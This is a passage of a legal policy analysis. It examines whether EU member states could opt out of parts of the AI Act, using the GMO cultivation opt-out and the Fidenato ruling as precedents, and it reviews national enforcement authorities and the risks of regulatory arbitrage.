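The EU authorises genetically modified organisms (GMOs) centrally, after a scientific assessment led by the European Food Safety Authority. For years, a state that opposed an authorised crop could not ban it without evidence of risk. Many governments had other objections, such as the effect on small farms, and these disputes slowed authorisations for everyone. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015), which is based on Article 114 like most of the AI Act, gave states two ways to keep a crop out.

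The first is a demand to the company to leave all or part of a country's territory out of an authorisation. A government may make it while the EU is considering or renewing the authorisation, and does not have to give reasons. The Commission forwards the demand to the company, which has 30 days to confirm that it wants the original territory. If the company does not confirm this, the authorisation excludes the area the government named.

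The second is a national ban, for cases where the company refuses the government's demand or the government made none in time. The ban must be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and the state must have compelling grounds, such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. The state can cite public policy only together with another ground, and it may not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. The government must send the Commission a draft and wait 75 days for comments, but does not have to follow them.

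Both ways affect only cultivation. Authorised seeds and products can still circulate throughout the EU, and the scientific assessment remains the same for every state. Since April 2017, the directive has also required states that grow GMOs to prevent contamination across the border into neighbours that ban the crop, unless geography makes this unnecessary.

Between April and October 2015, states could demand that their territory be excluded from the area where an already authorised crop could be grown. Nineteen states, including Italy, did so for MON 810, a maize engineered to resist insects. Monsanto, which held the authorisation, did not object, and the Commission adjusted the permitted area in March 2016.

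### The farmer who challenged it

Fidenato planted MON 810 again in 2021. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sentenza della Corte (Prima Sezione)* (2026), the Italian text of the judgment, he told inspectors that he was growing it only for research and would continue until the Court had considered whether the 2015 directive was lawful. In October the agriculture ministry gave him five days to shred and bury the plants. When he did not, forestry officers cut them down. In June 2023 the authorities fined him €50,000, half for maize in the province of Udine and half for that in Pordenone.

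Fidenato argued that an EU authorisation presupposes that a crop poses no concrete danger, so a state should not be able to narrow the authorisation without giving a reason. Two Italian courts referred the dispute to the Court of Justice. The European Parliament said he had invented the dispute to obtain a ruling, but the Court found no sign that he had colluded with the authorities who punished him.

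On 5 February 2026 the Court upheld the procedure in joined cases C-364/24 and C-393/24.

The Court reviewed the procedure's proportionality leniently because GMO policy involves complex political, economic and social choices, which give legislators wide discretion. It asked only whether the procedure was manifestly unsuited to its aims. The Court found that the procedure gave states flexibility on a question closely tied to local land and farming, while keeping a common risk assessment and making authorisations easier. The procedure also counted as harmonisation under Article 114 because it set common conditions for national bans.

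Businesses in Italy can still import products containing the maize, and consumers can buy them. The right to trade in GMO seed extends only as far as the seed's authorisation, so a farmer cannot rely on free movement to plant it in an excluded territory. The Court added that any restriction on trade would be justified and proportionate anyway.

**Discrimination.** The ban treats Italian and foreign seed alike. Differences between national laws are not discrimination under EU law if each law applies equally to everyone it covers. The Court also accepted that farmers in different states are not in comparable situations, because growing GMOs depends so much on location. Within Italy, farmers who want to plant GMOs differ from those who do not, since GMO crops can affect other people's fields.

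The Court also allowed Italy to impose penalties for breaking the ban. It left the Italian courts to decide whether the amount of Fidenato's fine was fair.

### Why the company's silence mattered

Monsanto did not object within 30 days, which counted as tacit consent to the smaller territory. The Court reasoned that, because of this consent, the company could not complain that the ban restricted its trade or its freedom to do business, and Italy did not need to give reasons. If a company objects, a state that still wants a ban must have compelling grounds.

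This reasoning is hard on farmers such as Fidenato, who never consented but bore the consequences of Monsanto's decision not to fight 19 governments over a crop with a small European market. The Court answered that the freedom to do business does not give anyone a right to use a product whose sale or use is prohibited.

The judgment is also limited to the transitional procedure in which the company stays silent. The Court declined to examine the permanent rules, including bans imposed against a company's wishes, because they did not apply to Fidenato. The ruling suggests that the Court would view such bans favourably, but it does not settle the matter. Geraci, in *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market*, describes the judgment more broadly, as recognising a right to ban cultivation for compelling political, social or economic reasons.

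### Could the AI Act copy the GMO option?

An option for states to set stricter AI rules would be fairly easy to design. The Act could let states forbid, for example, emotion recognition in shops, while leaving companies free to sell the software for lawful uses elsewhere. As with the maize, the state would restrict a local use, and the common rules on the product would still apply.

But the AI Act has no equivalent of Monsanto's silence, because most providers of high-risk systems on the Annex III list will assess their own compliance and sell throughout the EU without an authorisation. A government would therefore have no authorised territory to adjust and usually no company to ask. An AI option would resemble the national GMO bans that the Court has not yet examined, so the government would probably need to give reasons and show that its measure was proportionate.

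An option to apply laxer rules is much harder to defend with *Fidenato*. The Court approved an arrangement that left the common risk assessment untouched, whereas a release from the high-risk rules would remove that assessment. People in other states would then be exposed to unchecked systems unless those states could block them, in which case companies would face the trade barriers that the GMO directive avoids.

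A laxer option would be easiest to defend if it were limited to local use. Parliament and the Council might, for instance, let states exempt small town councils from some deployer duties, while providers still had to meet every requirement. The wide discretion the Court recognised in *Fidenato* would support this. The Charter would still apply to the councils, and the government would have to explain why residents needed less protection than people elsewhere.

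### What each precedent supports

The table compares the precedents on their legal rank, their effect, their subject and the kind of national rule they allow.

| Precedent | Legal rank | Does it really exempt? | Products or state conduct? | Stricter or laxer rules? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter protocol | Primary law | No general exemption; effect on some social rights undecided | State conduct and national laws | Laxer, if it had any effect |
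| Danish and Irish protocols | Primary law | Yes, with a condition for Ireland | State conduct, mainly policing | Either |
| GMO option | Secondary law | Yes, but only from permission to grow a crop | Use of a product, not its sale | Stricter only |

The Charter protocol has the legal rank that an opt-out from parts of the AI Act would need, but not the effect that a government would want. It is useful mainly as an example of how not to draft one.

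The Danish and Irish protocols are good precedents for releasing a state's own authorities from EU rules in a sensitive field. They could support a protocol on the use of AI in courts or border control, for example. They are weak precedents for releasing companies, because they leave companies' duties under the AI Act intact.

The GMO option is the best precedent for changing the AI Act without changing the treaties. It supports letting every member state ban a use of AI that is legal elsewhere in the EU. It offers little help to governments that want lighter duties for their AI industry.

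None of the three lets a named state apply laxer rules to a product, but Sweden has such an exemption. The EU bans the sale of snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip. Sweden's accession treaty has exempted the country from that ban since it joined in 1995, provided it keeps snus off the market in the other member states. The treaties can therefore accommodate a permanent exemption of this kind. But Sweden obtained it while negotiating to join, for a traditional product that customs officers can stop at a border. A current member state seeking the same for AI would have less bargaining power and would have to explain how it would keep software from crossing the border.

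## How much national variation does the AI Act already allow?

Most of the national variation the AI Act already allows concerns how police, employers and public bodies use AI. States have almost no say over what companies must do before they sell a system, and none over general-purpose models. Where the Act gives governments a choice, it usually lets them add protection rather than remove it. The widest differences so far are in enforcement. In June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, only nine of the 27 states had named the authorities that the Act requires.

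### The options open to every state

*The EU AI Act*, a guide by Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, lists dozens of tasks for governments, most of them administrative. The table shows the main provisions that let a government affect how strict the rules are in its own country.

| Article | What a state may do | Stricter or laxer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2(3) | Use AI exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes outside the Act | Either |
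| 2(11) | Protect workers better when employers use AI | Stricter only |
| 5(2) and 5(5) | Permit live identification by police for the listed purposes, or add further limits | Laxer than the basic ban, within fixed limits, or stricter |
| 26(10) | Add limits on searches of recorded footage | Stricter only |
| 46 | Allow a high-risk system into use before its checks are complete | Laxer, for a limited time |
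| 57 | Design its own supervised testing scheme | Neither, in principle |
| 99 | Set penalties up to EU maximums, and decide how far public bodies can be fined | Either |

Article 2(11) gives governments the most room to be stricter. They may keep or pass laws that favour workers where employers use AI, and may let unions and employers agree on such rules. Spain already had a law of this kind, which since 2021 has required companies to tell workers' representatives how the algorithms that affect working conditions operate. A state could go further and forbid employers to dismiss anyone on the basis of an AI system's score. But it could not use Article 2(11) to make software companies redesign their products, because the article covers only what employers do.

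A government that chooses to let police use live facial recognition, as Sweden has, may permit all or only some of the purposes listed in Article 5. It must send its law to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it. Abdullah Elbi, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, expects some fragmentation between countries as a result, according to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*.

Article 99 caps fines for large companies at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices, and at €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches. Each state writes its own penalty rules within these limits and may add warnings or criminal penalties. Article 99(8) also lets each state decide "to what extent" authorities can fine public bodies. This wording may not permit a complete exemption, but a government could set a very low maximum for its own police and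 hospitals. They would still have all the duties of a deployer but would face little financial risk for ignoring them.

### National security and emergencies

The Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security covers AI systems used "exclusively" for those purposes. If an intelligence service lends its face-matching system to police who are looking for burglars, the Act applies to the police.

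Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, examined more than 100 documents from the negotiations and reported that France had led a campaign for exemptions for police and border agencies. Biometric Update, summarizing the report, suggests that police with national security concerns could use biometric surveillance at climate protests. This goes further than the Act's text supports, because policing a protest is not normally an exclusively national security purpose. The Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by stating that a measure serves national security. However, a false claim may be hard to detect because the operations are usually secret.

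A national authority may use the emergency derogation in Article 46 to protect public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. In urgent cases, police and civil protection services can start using a system before requesting authorisation. If the authority refuses, the services must stop using it and discard the results.

The authority may approve a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so Article 46 postpones the formal assessment without lowering the standard. The authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. The article will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

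### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a new AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Each state must set up at least one or share one with other states.

In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) reviewed all 27 member states' preparations for sandboxes as of June 2025. Ahern warned that different national designs could lead to different interpretations of the Act, and that companies might look for the most accommodating regulator. But they would gain only a limited advantage, because a regulator cannot suspend the Act's rules inside a sandbox, and completing one creates no presumption that a company's system complies. Participants who follow the regulator's guidance in good faith do avoid fines under the Act, but they remain liable for any damage they cause.

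The Digital Omnibus addressed part of this problem by letting the Commission set common rules on how states govern their sandboxes and letting the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises.

The European Union's amending regulation also created an option for states to let companies test AI in real-world conditions in products such as cars and aircraft, whose AI requirements come mainly from separate product laws (recital 27). A state that uses this option must first write a framework for the tests and notify the Commission.

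### What states cannot change

The AI Act leaves states more room to add rules for police and employers than for companies that develop AI. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) explains that the Act fully harmonises the duties of high-risk providers, which leaves states very little room to add to them. For example, France could not require developers of recruitment software to pass an extra French audit, and Estonia could not excuse its start-ups from keeping documentation. Irina Orssich, an AI Office official, has said that states may introduce stricter rules than the Act requires but not more relaxed ones, according to Biometric Update. Her statement is broadly correct for police and employers, but not for AI developers.

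States have even less influence over general-purpose models, because the Commission also enforces those rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before then, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That team covers the most advanced models for all 27 states, so a staff shortage would weaken enforcement everywhere without creating differences between countries.

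### The AI Office's powers over systems

The Digital Omnibus also took some AI systems out of national hands. Under the amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises the providers of two groups of systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same corporate group;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that themselves qualify as one under the EU's Digital Services Act.

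The original article covered only systems whose developer had also made the model and did not mention platforms. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

Within the first group, national authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure, and certain police, border, court and financial systems.

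If Google builds a job-applicant screening tool on its Gemini model, the AI Office supervises Google. If an unrelated Spanish start-up builds a similar tool on Gemini, the Spanish authority supervises the start-up. That authority also supervises any unrelated employer in Madrid that uses either tool.

A national authority that suspects a breach within the AI Office's remit can ask the Office to act. Within four months, the Office must announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. It must also notify the national authority before banning or withdrawing a system from that country's market.

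A government therefore cannot protect a large AI company on its territory by declining to investigate it, and a national authority that considers the AI Office too lenient cannot use the Act to take over the case.

### Does the Act displace more national law than it replaces?

*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Act's main effect is probably pre-emption, the displacement of national power over AI. The Act covers almost the whole field of AI systems but places substantive duties on only a fraction of them. It largely prevents member states from legislating on the rest, and does not replace national requirements with EU ones. The article does not object to harmonisation, but argues that the Act's true purpose was to prevent fragmentation and that an honest debate about its future has to start by recognising this.

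The Act generally requires companion chatbots for adults to disclose that they are machines, but has few other rules for them. It might still prevent Belgium, for example, from limiting how long people can talk to such a chatbot each day, even though the Act itself sets no time limit.

How far the AI Act pre-empts national law is unsettled. Under Protocol No 25 to the treaties, when the EU legislates in a field it shares with the member states, its action covers only the elements that the EU law governs. Belgium could argue that the AI Act does not govern time limits. The Commission could reply that the Act governs AI systems as a whole and deliberately leaves low-risk ones unrestricted. Recital 1, which rules out national restrictions that the Act does not authorise, supports the Commission, but recitals are not binding.

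States also keep their general laws on matters such as crime and contracts, which apply to AI as they do to other technology. Italy's 2025 AI law makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes, a provision that resembles ordinary criminal law. It also requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI. That rule seems more open to challenge because it restricts access to AI systems specifically.

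According to Gill-Pedro, pre-emption does not reach a public body's decision about its own use of AI. Article 27, on fundamental rights assessments, mostly binds public bodies. The European Parliament wanted it to cover all deployers of high-risk systems, but the final text covers few private companies, mainly those that provide public services, score borrowers or price life and health insurance.

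Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum standard. A city council may carry out a more demanding assessment, assess systems that the article does not cover, or decide not to use AI at all. A company that loses a sale as a result could not challenge the decision under the EU's internal market rules.

This argument draws on *Keck and Mithouard* (1993), a case that arose after France prosecuted two traders for reselling goods at a loss. The Court of Justice distinguished requirements for a product, such as its composition or label, from "selling arrangements", such as rules on prices. Selling arrangements fall outside the ban on trade restrictions if they apply to all traders and affect domestic and imported goods equally. Gill-Pedro considers a council's refusal to deploy AI similar because it does not change the requirements for the product itself.

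The comparison is convincing for one council but weaker for a national law that bars all state schools from using exam-marking software. Schools may be almost the only customers, so the law could close the market as effectively as a ban on the product. A council that rejected only foreign systems would also face problems under EU procurement law.

The two arguments are compatible, and both affect which governments would need an opt-out. A government that distrusts AI in its own offices can usually refuse to use it, but one that wants to regulate companion chatbots may need to regain the power to legislate. An exemption from the high-risk duties would not restore that power if the rest of the Act still prevented national restrictions.

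### Who enforces the Act in each country?

Each state had to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems and can order them off the market. A notifying authority approves the organisations that carry out third-party checks.

Most states were late:

- One week before the deadline, 13 states had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law, as Pinto found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025).
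- In March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of the eight as still awaiting a final national decision.
- On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had named both kinds of authority. Another 12 had named one or had published plans, and six had named none. Of the five most populous states, only Italy was among the nine.

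Even nine is a lenient count, because it includes Denmark, which has assigned authorities for only part of the Act. When the transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, no Danish authority was responsible for them, because a supervision bill had lapsed at the March election. In B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, says that a person who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry objected that companies cannot postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year.

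States have also chosen very different bodies. Cyprus gave all the work to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, and Spain created an AI agency. As of June, Germany and Portugal planned to rely on their telecoms regulators and Luxembourg mainly on its data protection authority. Hungary named a government minister, which fits poorly with the Act's requirement that authorities act independently.

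*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Two-thirds of these 30 countries divide enforcement among several regulators, and about a quarter concentrate it in one main body. The classification is rough. For example, it lists the Netherlands as centralised, although a Dutch draft law from April divides enforcement among ten authorities.

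A state's choice of regulator could affect how it applies the Act. A data protection authority has long experience with complaints about individual rights, while a telecoms regulator is more used to supervising companies and markets, so they might look for different problems in the same exam-marking software. This is only a prediction, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply and there are no cases to compare.

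*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and finds that more than half apply the AI Act. Schrepel concludes that enforcing national rules now tests the single market more than the rules themselves do. The delays support this view, although a sizeable minority of the laws and bills evidently do something else.

### When weak enforcement works like an opt-out

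If a state has no national authority enforcing a rule, or has one that never investigates, companies and public bodies there can break the rule with little risk. The effect resembles an opt-out, but does not require the agreement of the other 26 states. Orssich acknowledged a mild version of this when she said that national authorities have "a tiny bit of margin" because they may take slightly different positions in practice.

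An undeclared opt-out protects companies less than a real one. The rule remains binding, so a new government or authority can start enforcing it, and a company that relied on the gap in enforcement has no defence. Some gaps are not deliberate, such as Denmark's, which came from an election. But a government that did not want to enforce the Act could blame a slow parliament, and for a year or two it would be hard to tell whether the delay was deliberate.

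Articles 79 and 81 of the Act set out a procedure for disputes between national authorities. Suppose that in 2028 the Finnish authority finds that a Croatian company's recruitment software discriminates against women, and the Croatian authority has done nothing about it.

1. The Finnish authority orders the company to correct the software, normally within 15 working days at most.
2. If the company does not comply, the authority restricts or withdraws the software in Finland. It informs the Commission and the other states.
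3. The Commission and the other states have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the Finnish measure counts as justified, and all the other states must restrict the software too.
4. If there is an objection, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. It has six months from Finland's notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. If it approves the measure, the other states must act. If it does not, Finland must withdraw the measure.

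One active authority can therefore get a product removed from the whole EU, even if the authority in the company's home country never investigates. This is a good remedy for weak enforcement against products sold across borders, provided at least one authority has the staff to find the problem.

The procedure helps much less when the problem is how someone uses a system within one country. If a Croatian ministry uses lawful software without the required human oversight, the Finnish authority has no power over the ministry. The main EU remedy is an infringement case against Croatia. The Commission has warned that it may also bring infringement cases against states that fail to name an authority.

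Infringement cases often take years. The Court of Justice can fine a state in its first judgment only if the state failed to notify the Commission of its national measures implementing a directive. The AI Act is a regulation, so the Commission would have to win one case and then, if the state did not comply, win a second before the Court could impose a fine. A government that wanted to leave the Act unenforced could do so most easily for its own public bodies.

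## Would an opt-out let developers escape the rules?

An opt-out would mostly not let developers escape the rules. The AI Act's duties depend on where a company sells a system and where people use it, so a developer in an exempt state would still need to follow the full rules to sell in the other 26. But companies in the exempt state could run AI systems there and send only the results abroad, and developers from anywhere could test immature systems on the state's residents. Experience with EU data protection law suggests that companies often benefit more from a lenient supervisor than from a formal exemption, and a state can have a lenient supervisor without an opt-out.

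### The duties follow the market

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to be based, sell or operate so that laxer rules apply. Whether it works depends on what triggers the rules. Corporate tax depends heavily on where a company is resident, so moving can lower its tax bill. Food safety rules depend on where the food is sold, so a producer can't avoid them by moving its head office.

The AI Act works mostly like food law. Three parts of its scope provision, reproduced in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 2*, matter most here. They cover:

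- providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put systems into service in the EU, wherever the provider is established (point (a) of Article 2(1));
- deployers that are established or located in the EU (point (b));
- providers and deployers in a third country, meaning one outside the EU, if the system's output is used in the EU (point (c)).

Under point (a), a developer in San Francisco and a developer in Lyon have the same duties when they sell to a hospital in Milan. Without point (c), a bank in Vienna could avoid the rules by hiring a company in Turkey to score its borrowers and importing only the scores.

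All three points treat the EU as a single territory. The article does not address a member state that is inside that territory but exempt from some of the rules.

### Five cases from State X

Suppose a small member state, State X, obtains a protocol under which the Act's high-risk chapter neither binds it nor applies on its territory, as in the Danish opt-out. It is 2028, and the high-risk rules apply everywhere else in the EU. The product in the first four cases is software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

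| Case | Do the high-risk duties apply? | Who could lose protection? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company in X sells to employers in X | No | Applicants in X |
| A company in X sells to employers in Germany | Yes | Almost nobody |
| A German company sells to employers in X | No | Applicants in X |
| An agency in X runs the software and sends rankings to a German employer | Probably not | Applicants in Germany |
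| A company in X releases a general-purpose model | No, but the separate rules for models do | Nobody, as a result of this exemption |

**Sales in X.** The developer could skip the risk management, documentation and conformity assessment that the Act requires elsewhere, and the Act would not require employers to have a competent person oversee the software. Applicants would keep their rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and under EU discrimination law. The Act's bans would still apply. A German developer would get the same relief on its sales in X as a local one, so the exemption would give it no reason to move there.

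A developer in X that supplies a German employer places its software on the market in Germany, where the high-risk chapter applies. Resold copies are the only difficulty, because the Act defines placing on the market as the *first* supply on the EU market, and X is part of that market. A wholesaler that bought copies in X and resold them in Germany could argue that the first supply took place in X, where the developer had no duties. The rules for importers would not apply, because they cover products from third countries. But German distributors must check that a high-risk system has its CE mark and declaration of conformity before they sell it, and the copies from X would have neither.

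If a German employer logs into software hosted in X to get rankings, the employer is a deployer in Germany and the developer has supplied a customer there. The full rules apply wherever the servers are.

The outcome changes if a recruitment agency in X runs the software itself and emails the employer a ranked list. The agency is then the deployer, and it is based in X and bought the software there. Point (c) would cover the same agency in Turkey but not in X, because X is not a third country. Companies in X would thus have an advantage over companies outside the EU. Critics see a similar problem in Irish police analysing footage for foreign forces.

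A German authority could reply that the employer is the real deployer, because the agency acts on its instructions. Applicants could also rely on the GDPR. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The GDPR restricts such decisions, but it does not require the risk management or testing that the AI Act does. The protocol's drafters could close the gap with one sentence treating X as a third country under the high-risk chapter.

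**A general-purpose model.** X's exemption would not cover the separate rules for these models, which the AI Office would still enforce.

Even an exemption from the model rules would help a developer little, because a model that anyone in the EU can download or use online is on the market in every member state. To benefit, the developer would have to confine the model to X. A German company might then build a product on it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the duties of importers and distributors apply only to AI systems, so they would not cover the model itself. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market and another company builds it into a system sold there, that company counts as the model's provider. The same solution could work for a model confined to X.

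### Would Germany have to admit X's products?

A company in X might argue that a product legal in one member state must be legal in all of them. Article 34 TFEU prohibits restrictions on imports between member states. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the Court of Justice ruled against Germany for keeping out a French blackcurrant liqueur that contained less alcohol than German law required. The ruling established the principle of mutual recognition, under which a state must normally admit goods lawfully on sale in another member state, even if they do not meet its own technical rules.

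*Regulation (EU) 2019/515* sets out how authorities must apply the principle, and its definition of "lawfully marketed" favours X. Under Article 3(1), goods meet that definition if they comply with the rules of the state where they are on sale, or if that state has no rules for them. A camera that detects cheating in exams, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, would therefore be lawfully marketed in X without any of the Act's checks, provided that customers there could buy it.

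The argument would still fail in Germany. The regulation applies only when an authority relies on a national technical rule about something the EU has not harmonised, but an authority that stopped the camera would be enforcing the AI Act. The regulation also covers only goods, so it would not help a company that supplies software online. That company could invoke the treaty freedom to provide services, which has similar exceptions.

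The company could then argue that the AI Act itself breaches Article 34. In *Swedish Match* (C-210/03, 2004), the Court rejected a similar argument about snus, a tobacco product that is legal in Sweden but banned in the rest of the EU. It held that protecting health justified any restriction on trade that the ban caused. The Court would probably accept the AI Act's aims as a justification too, although biased hiring software is a less direct danger to health than tobacco.

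Mutual recognition would be a more serious problem if Parliament and the Council made the high-risk chapter optional for every state. A German law that kept the duties might then count as a national technical rule, and Germany would have to show that it was proportionate and served a public interest, such as security or consumer protection. Under Article 5(3) of Regulation 2019/515, the company could normally keep selling its camera while the authority assessed it. Perhaps few companies would try this, since, according to the regulation's preamble, an evaluation from 2014 to 2016 found that mutual recognition was not working as it should. Even so, developers would have an argument that a protocol for X alone would not give them.

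### What companies would do with a small exempt market

In a race to the bottom, governments compete for companies by relaxing their rules, until standards are lower than any government wanted. The best-known example is US company law. William Cary, a former head of the US securities regulator, argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted large companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so competition might also improve the rules.

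Both arguments depend on a company keeping its chosen rules wherever it does business. A company registered in Delaware follows Delaware law on its internal affairs even if all its customers are in California. But under the AI Act, a company that moved to X could not rely on X's lighter duties when it sold in Germany, so the theory predicts little relocation to X.

A rival theory, the Brussels effect, predicts that companies will adopt the strictest standard everywhere. In the legal scholar Anu Bradford's version, described in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025), companies follow EU rules worldwide if the EU market is too large to abandon and separate versions for other markets would cost too much. Both conditions seem easier to meet inside the EU, where the other 26 states would be a far larger market than X. Multinationals would then sell the same compliant products in X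 as elsewhere, and the exemption would matter mainly to local developers with no customers abroad.

Crum doubts that the AI Act will have a strong Brussels effect, partly because the AI market may turn out to be less concentrated than the internet platform market. If so, X could have many small developers that sell only at home, and its residents would be more exposed than the theory suggests.

Evidence from websites shows that companies make separate versions when it is cheap and profitable. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited the same 525 popular websites from servers in ten countries. On average, the sites connected to 50.5 percent fewer trackers when visited from Germany or Spain than from outside the EU. Only 28 percent of the sites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck conclude that EU law has a moderate Brussels effect but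 acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU and few others.

Companies can easily switch trackers on for one country, and trackers earn them money. Many of the AI Act's high-risk duties differ because they concern how a company develops a system. Once a developer has tested its software for bias and documented the results for Germany, it saves nothing by withholding that work from X. It could still save money by leaving out human oversight or by selling X an older version that it had never tested.

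Companies have sometimes applied one member state's demands across the EU. In December 2021 the French data protection authority penalised Google and Meta for cookie banners that made it harder to refuse tracking than to accept it. Google then changed its banner across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France, according to *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026).

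Companies have also delayed AI products in the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, about two months later than in most of the world, after the Irish data protection authority raised concerns. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024 at the request of the same authority and launched a limited version in March 2025. Apple held back several AI features in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

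These are individual examples, and a company may blame regulation for a delay that also has technical or commercial causes. None of the three companies' disputes concerned the AI Act's high-risk rules, which did not yet apply. State X's exemption would not have brought the products to its residents sooner, because data protection and competition law would still have applied there.

In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy alone for about four weeks, after the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data. A developer can therefore treat one member state differently. But Italy's intervention also led to changes elsewhere. When the service returned, OpenAI let people across Europe object to the use of their data for training.

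### Moving headquarters

A large developer would gain little from moving to X, but a start-up might gain more. A start-up's first customers are often local, so it could sell in X while small and pay for compliance only when it expanded into Germany. Investors might prefer such a company to one that faced the full rules from its first sale.

Research on the GDPR gives this idea some support. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the US from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 20.63 percent relative to deals in US ventures, and the amount invested fell by 13.15 percent. Deals by EU investors fell by less, and the decline was not statistically significant. The effects were stronger for new and data-related ventures.

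The GDPR also covers American companies that serve people in the EU, so the result suggests that a law can affect where investors put their money even if it applies to foreign competitors. But the study compares the whole EU with the US, so it cannot show how much investment would move from Germany to an exempt neighbour. Jia and colleagues also attribute part of the effect to uncertainty about what the GDPR required. A start-up in X would face similar uncertainty about the AI Act as soon as it planned to sell abroad.

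X's small market would limit the benefit further. A developer that postponed its risk management and documentation might have to rebuild its product before expanding, which could cost more than following the rules from the start.

### Choosing a lenient supervisor

Location matters more under the GDPR than under the AI Act. A company that handles personal data in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. McDonagh explains in *European Data Protection Board clarifies the one-stop-shop test* that the main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices decides why and how it uses the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has said that companies may not shop for a regulator and that the test must rest on objective criteria.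 However, a company can change the facts on which the test depends by moving the people who make these decisions.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties report *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023). Cooper's *Ireland imposes half of all EU GDPR fines in 2024* reports that the commission had been the lead on 87 percent of 1,853 cross-border complaints, though that total probably includes only complaints that reached the Irish office.

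Critics regard Ireland as too lenient. ICCL calculated that other European authorities had overruled 75 percent of Ireland's decisions in EU-level cases, demanding tougher enforcement. They had overruled only one other country, once.

The fines seem to show the opposite. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its fines since May 2018 at €4.04 billion, including €530 million against TikTok in 2025 for transferring Europeans' data to China. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ, citing a law firm's survey, put the total for Europe at €7.1 billion and reported that Ireland had imposed eight of the ten largest fines.

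But these totals are a poor measure of how strict Ireland is. It supervises the largest companies, and the maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. Ireland imposed the record fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, because the European board overruled the Irish authority, which had not proposed a fine.

Companies have also paid very little so far. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported in January that the commission had collected about €20 million, roughly 0.5 percent of the total. This is mainly because appeals are lengthy and a fine becomes payable only once a court confirms it, according to the commission's website.

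The authority has become more active. It concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, up from 145 the year before, and had 295 staff by the end of the year. In 2025 it also opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' data from X, formerly Twitter, to train AI models. It opened another into X's chatbot Grok in February 2026, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). The EU has also adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases and make national procedures more alike, according to Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*.

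Lenient data protection probably did not attract the companies to Ireland. Google and Facebook chose Dublin for their European headquarters in the 2000s, long before the GDPR created lead authorities, and Ireland's low corporate tax is a more obvious reason. The Irish experience is better evidence that one country's supervisor can slow enforcement for the whole EU than that companies move to find a lenient one.

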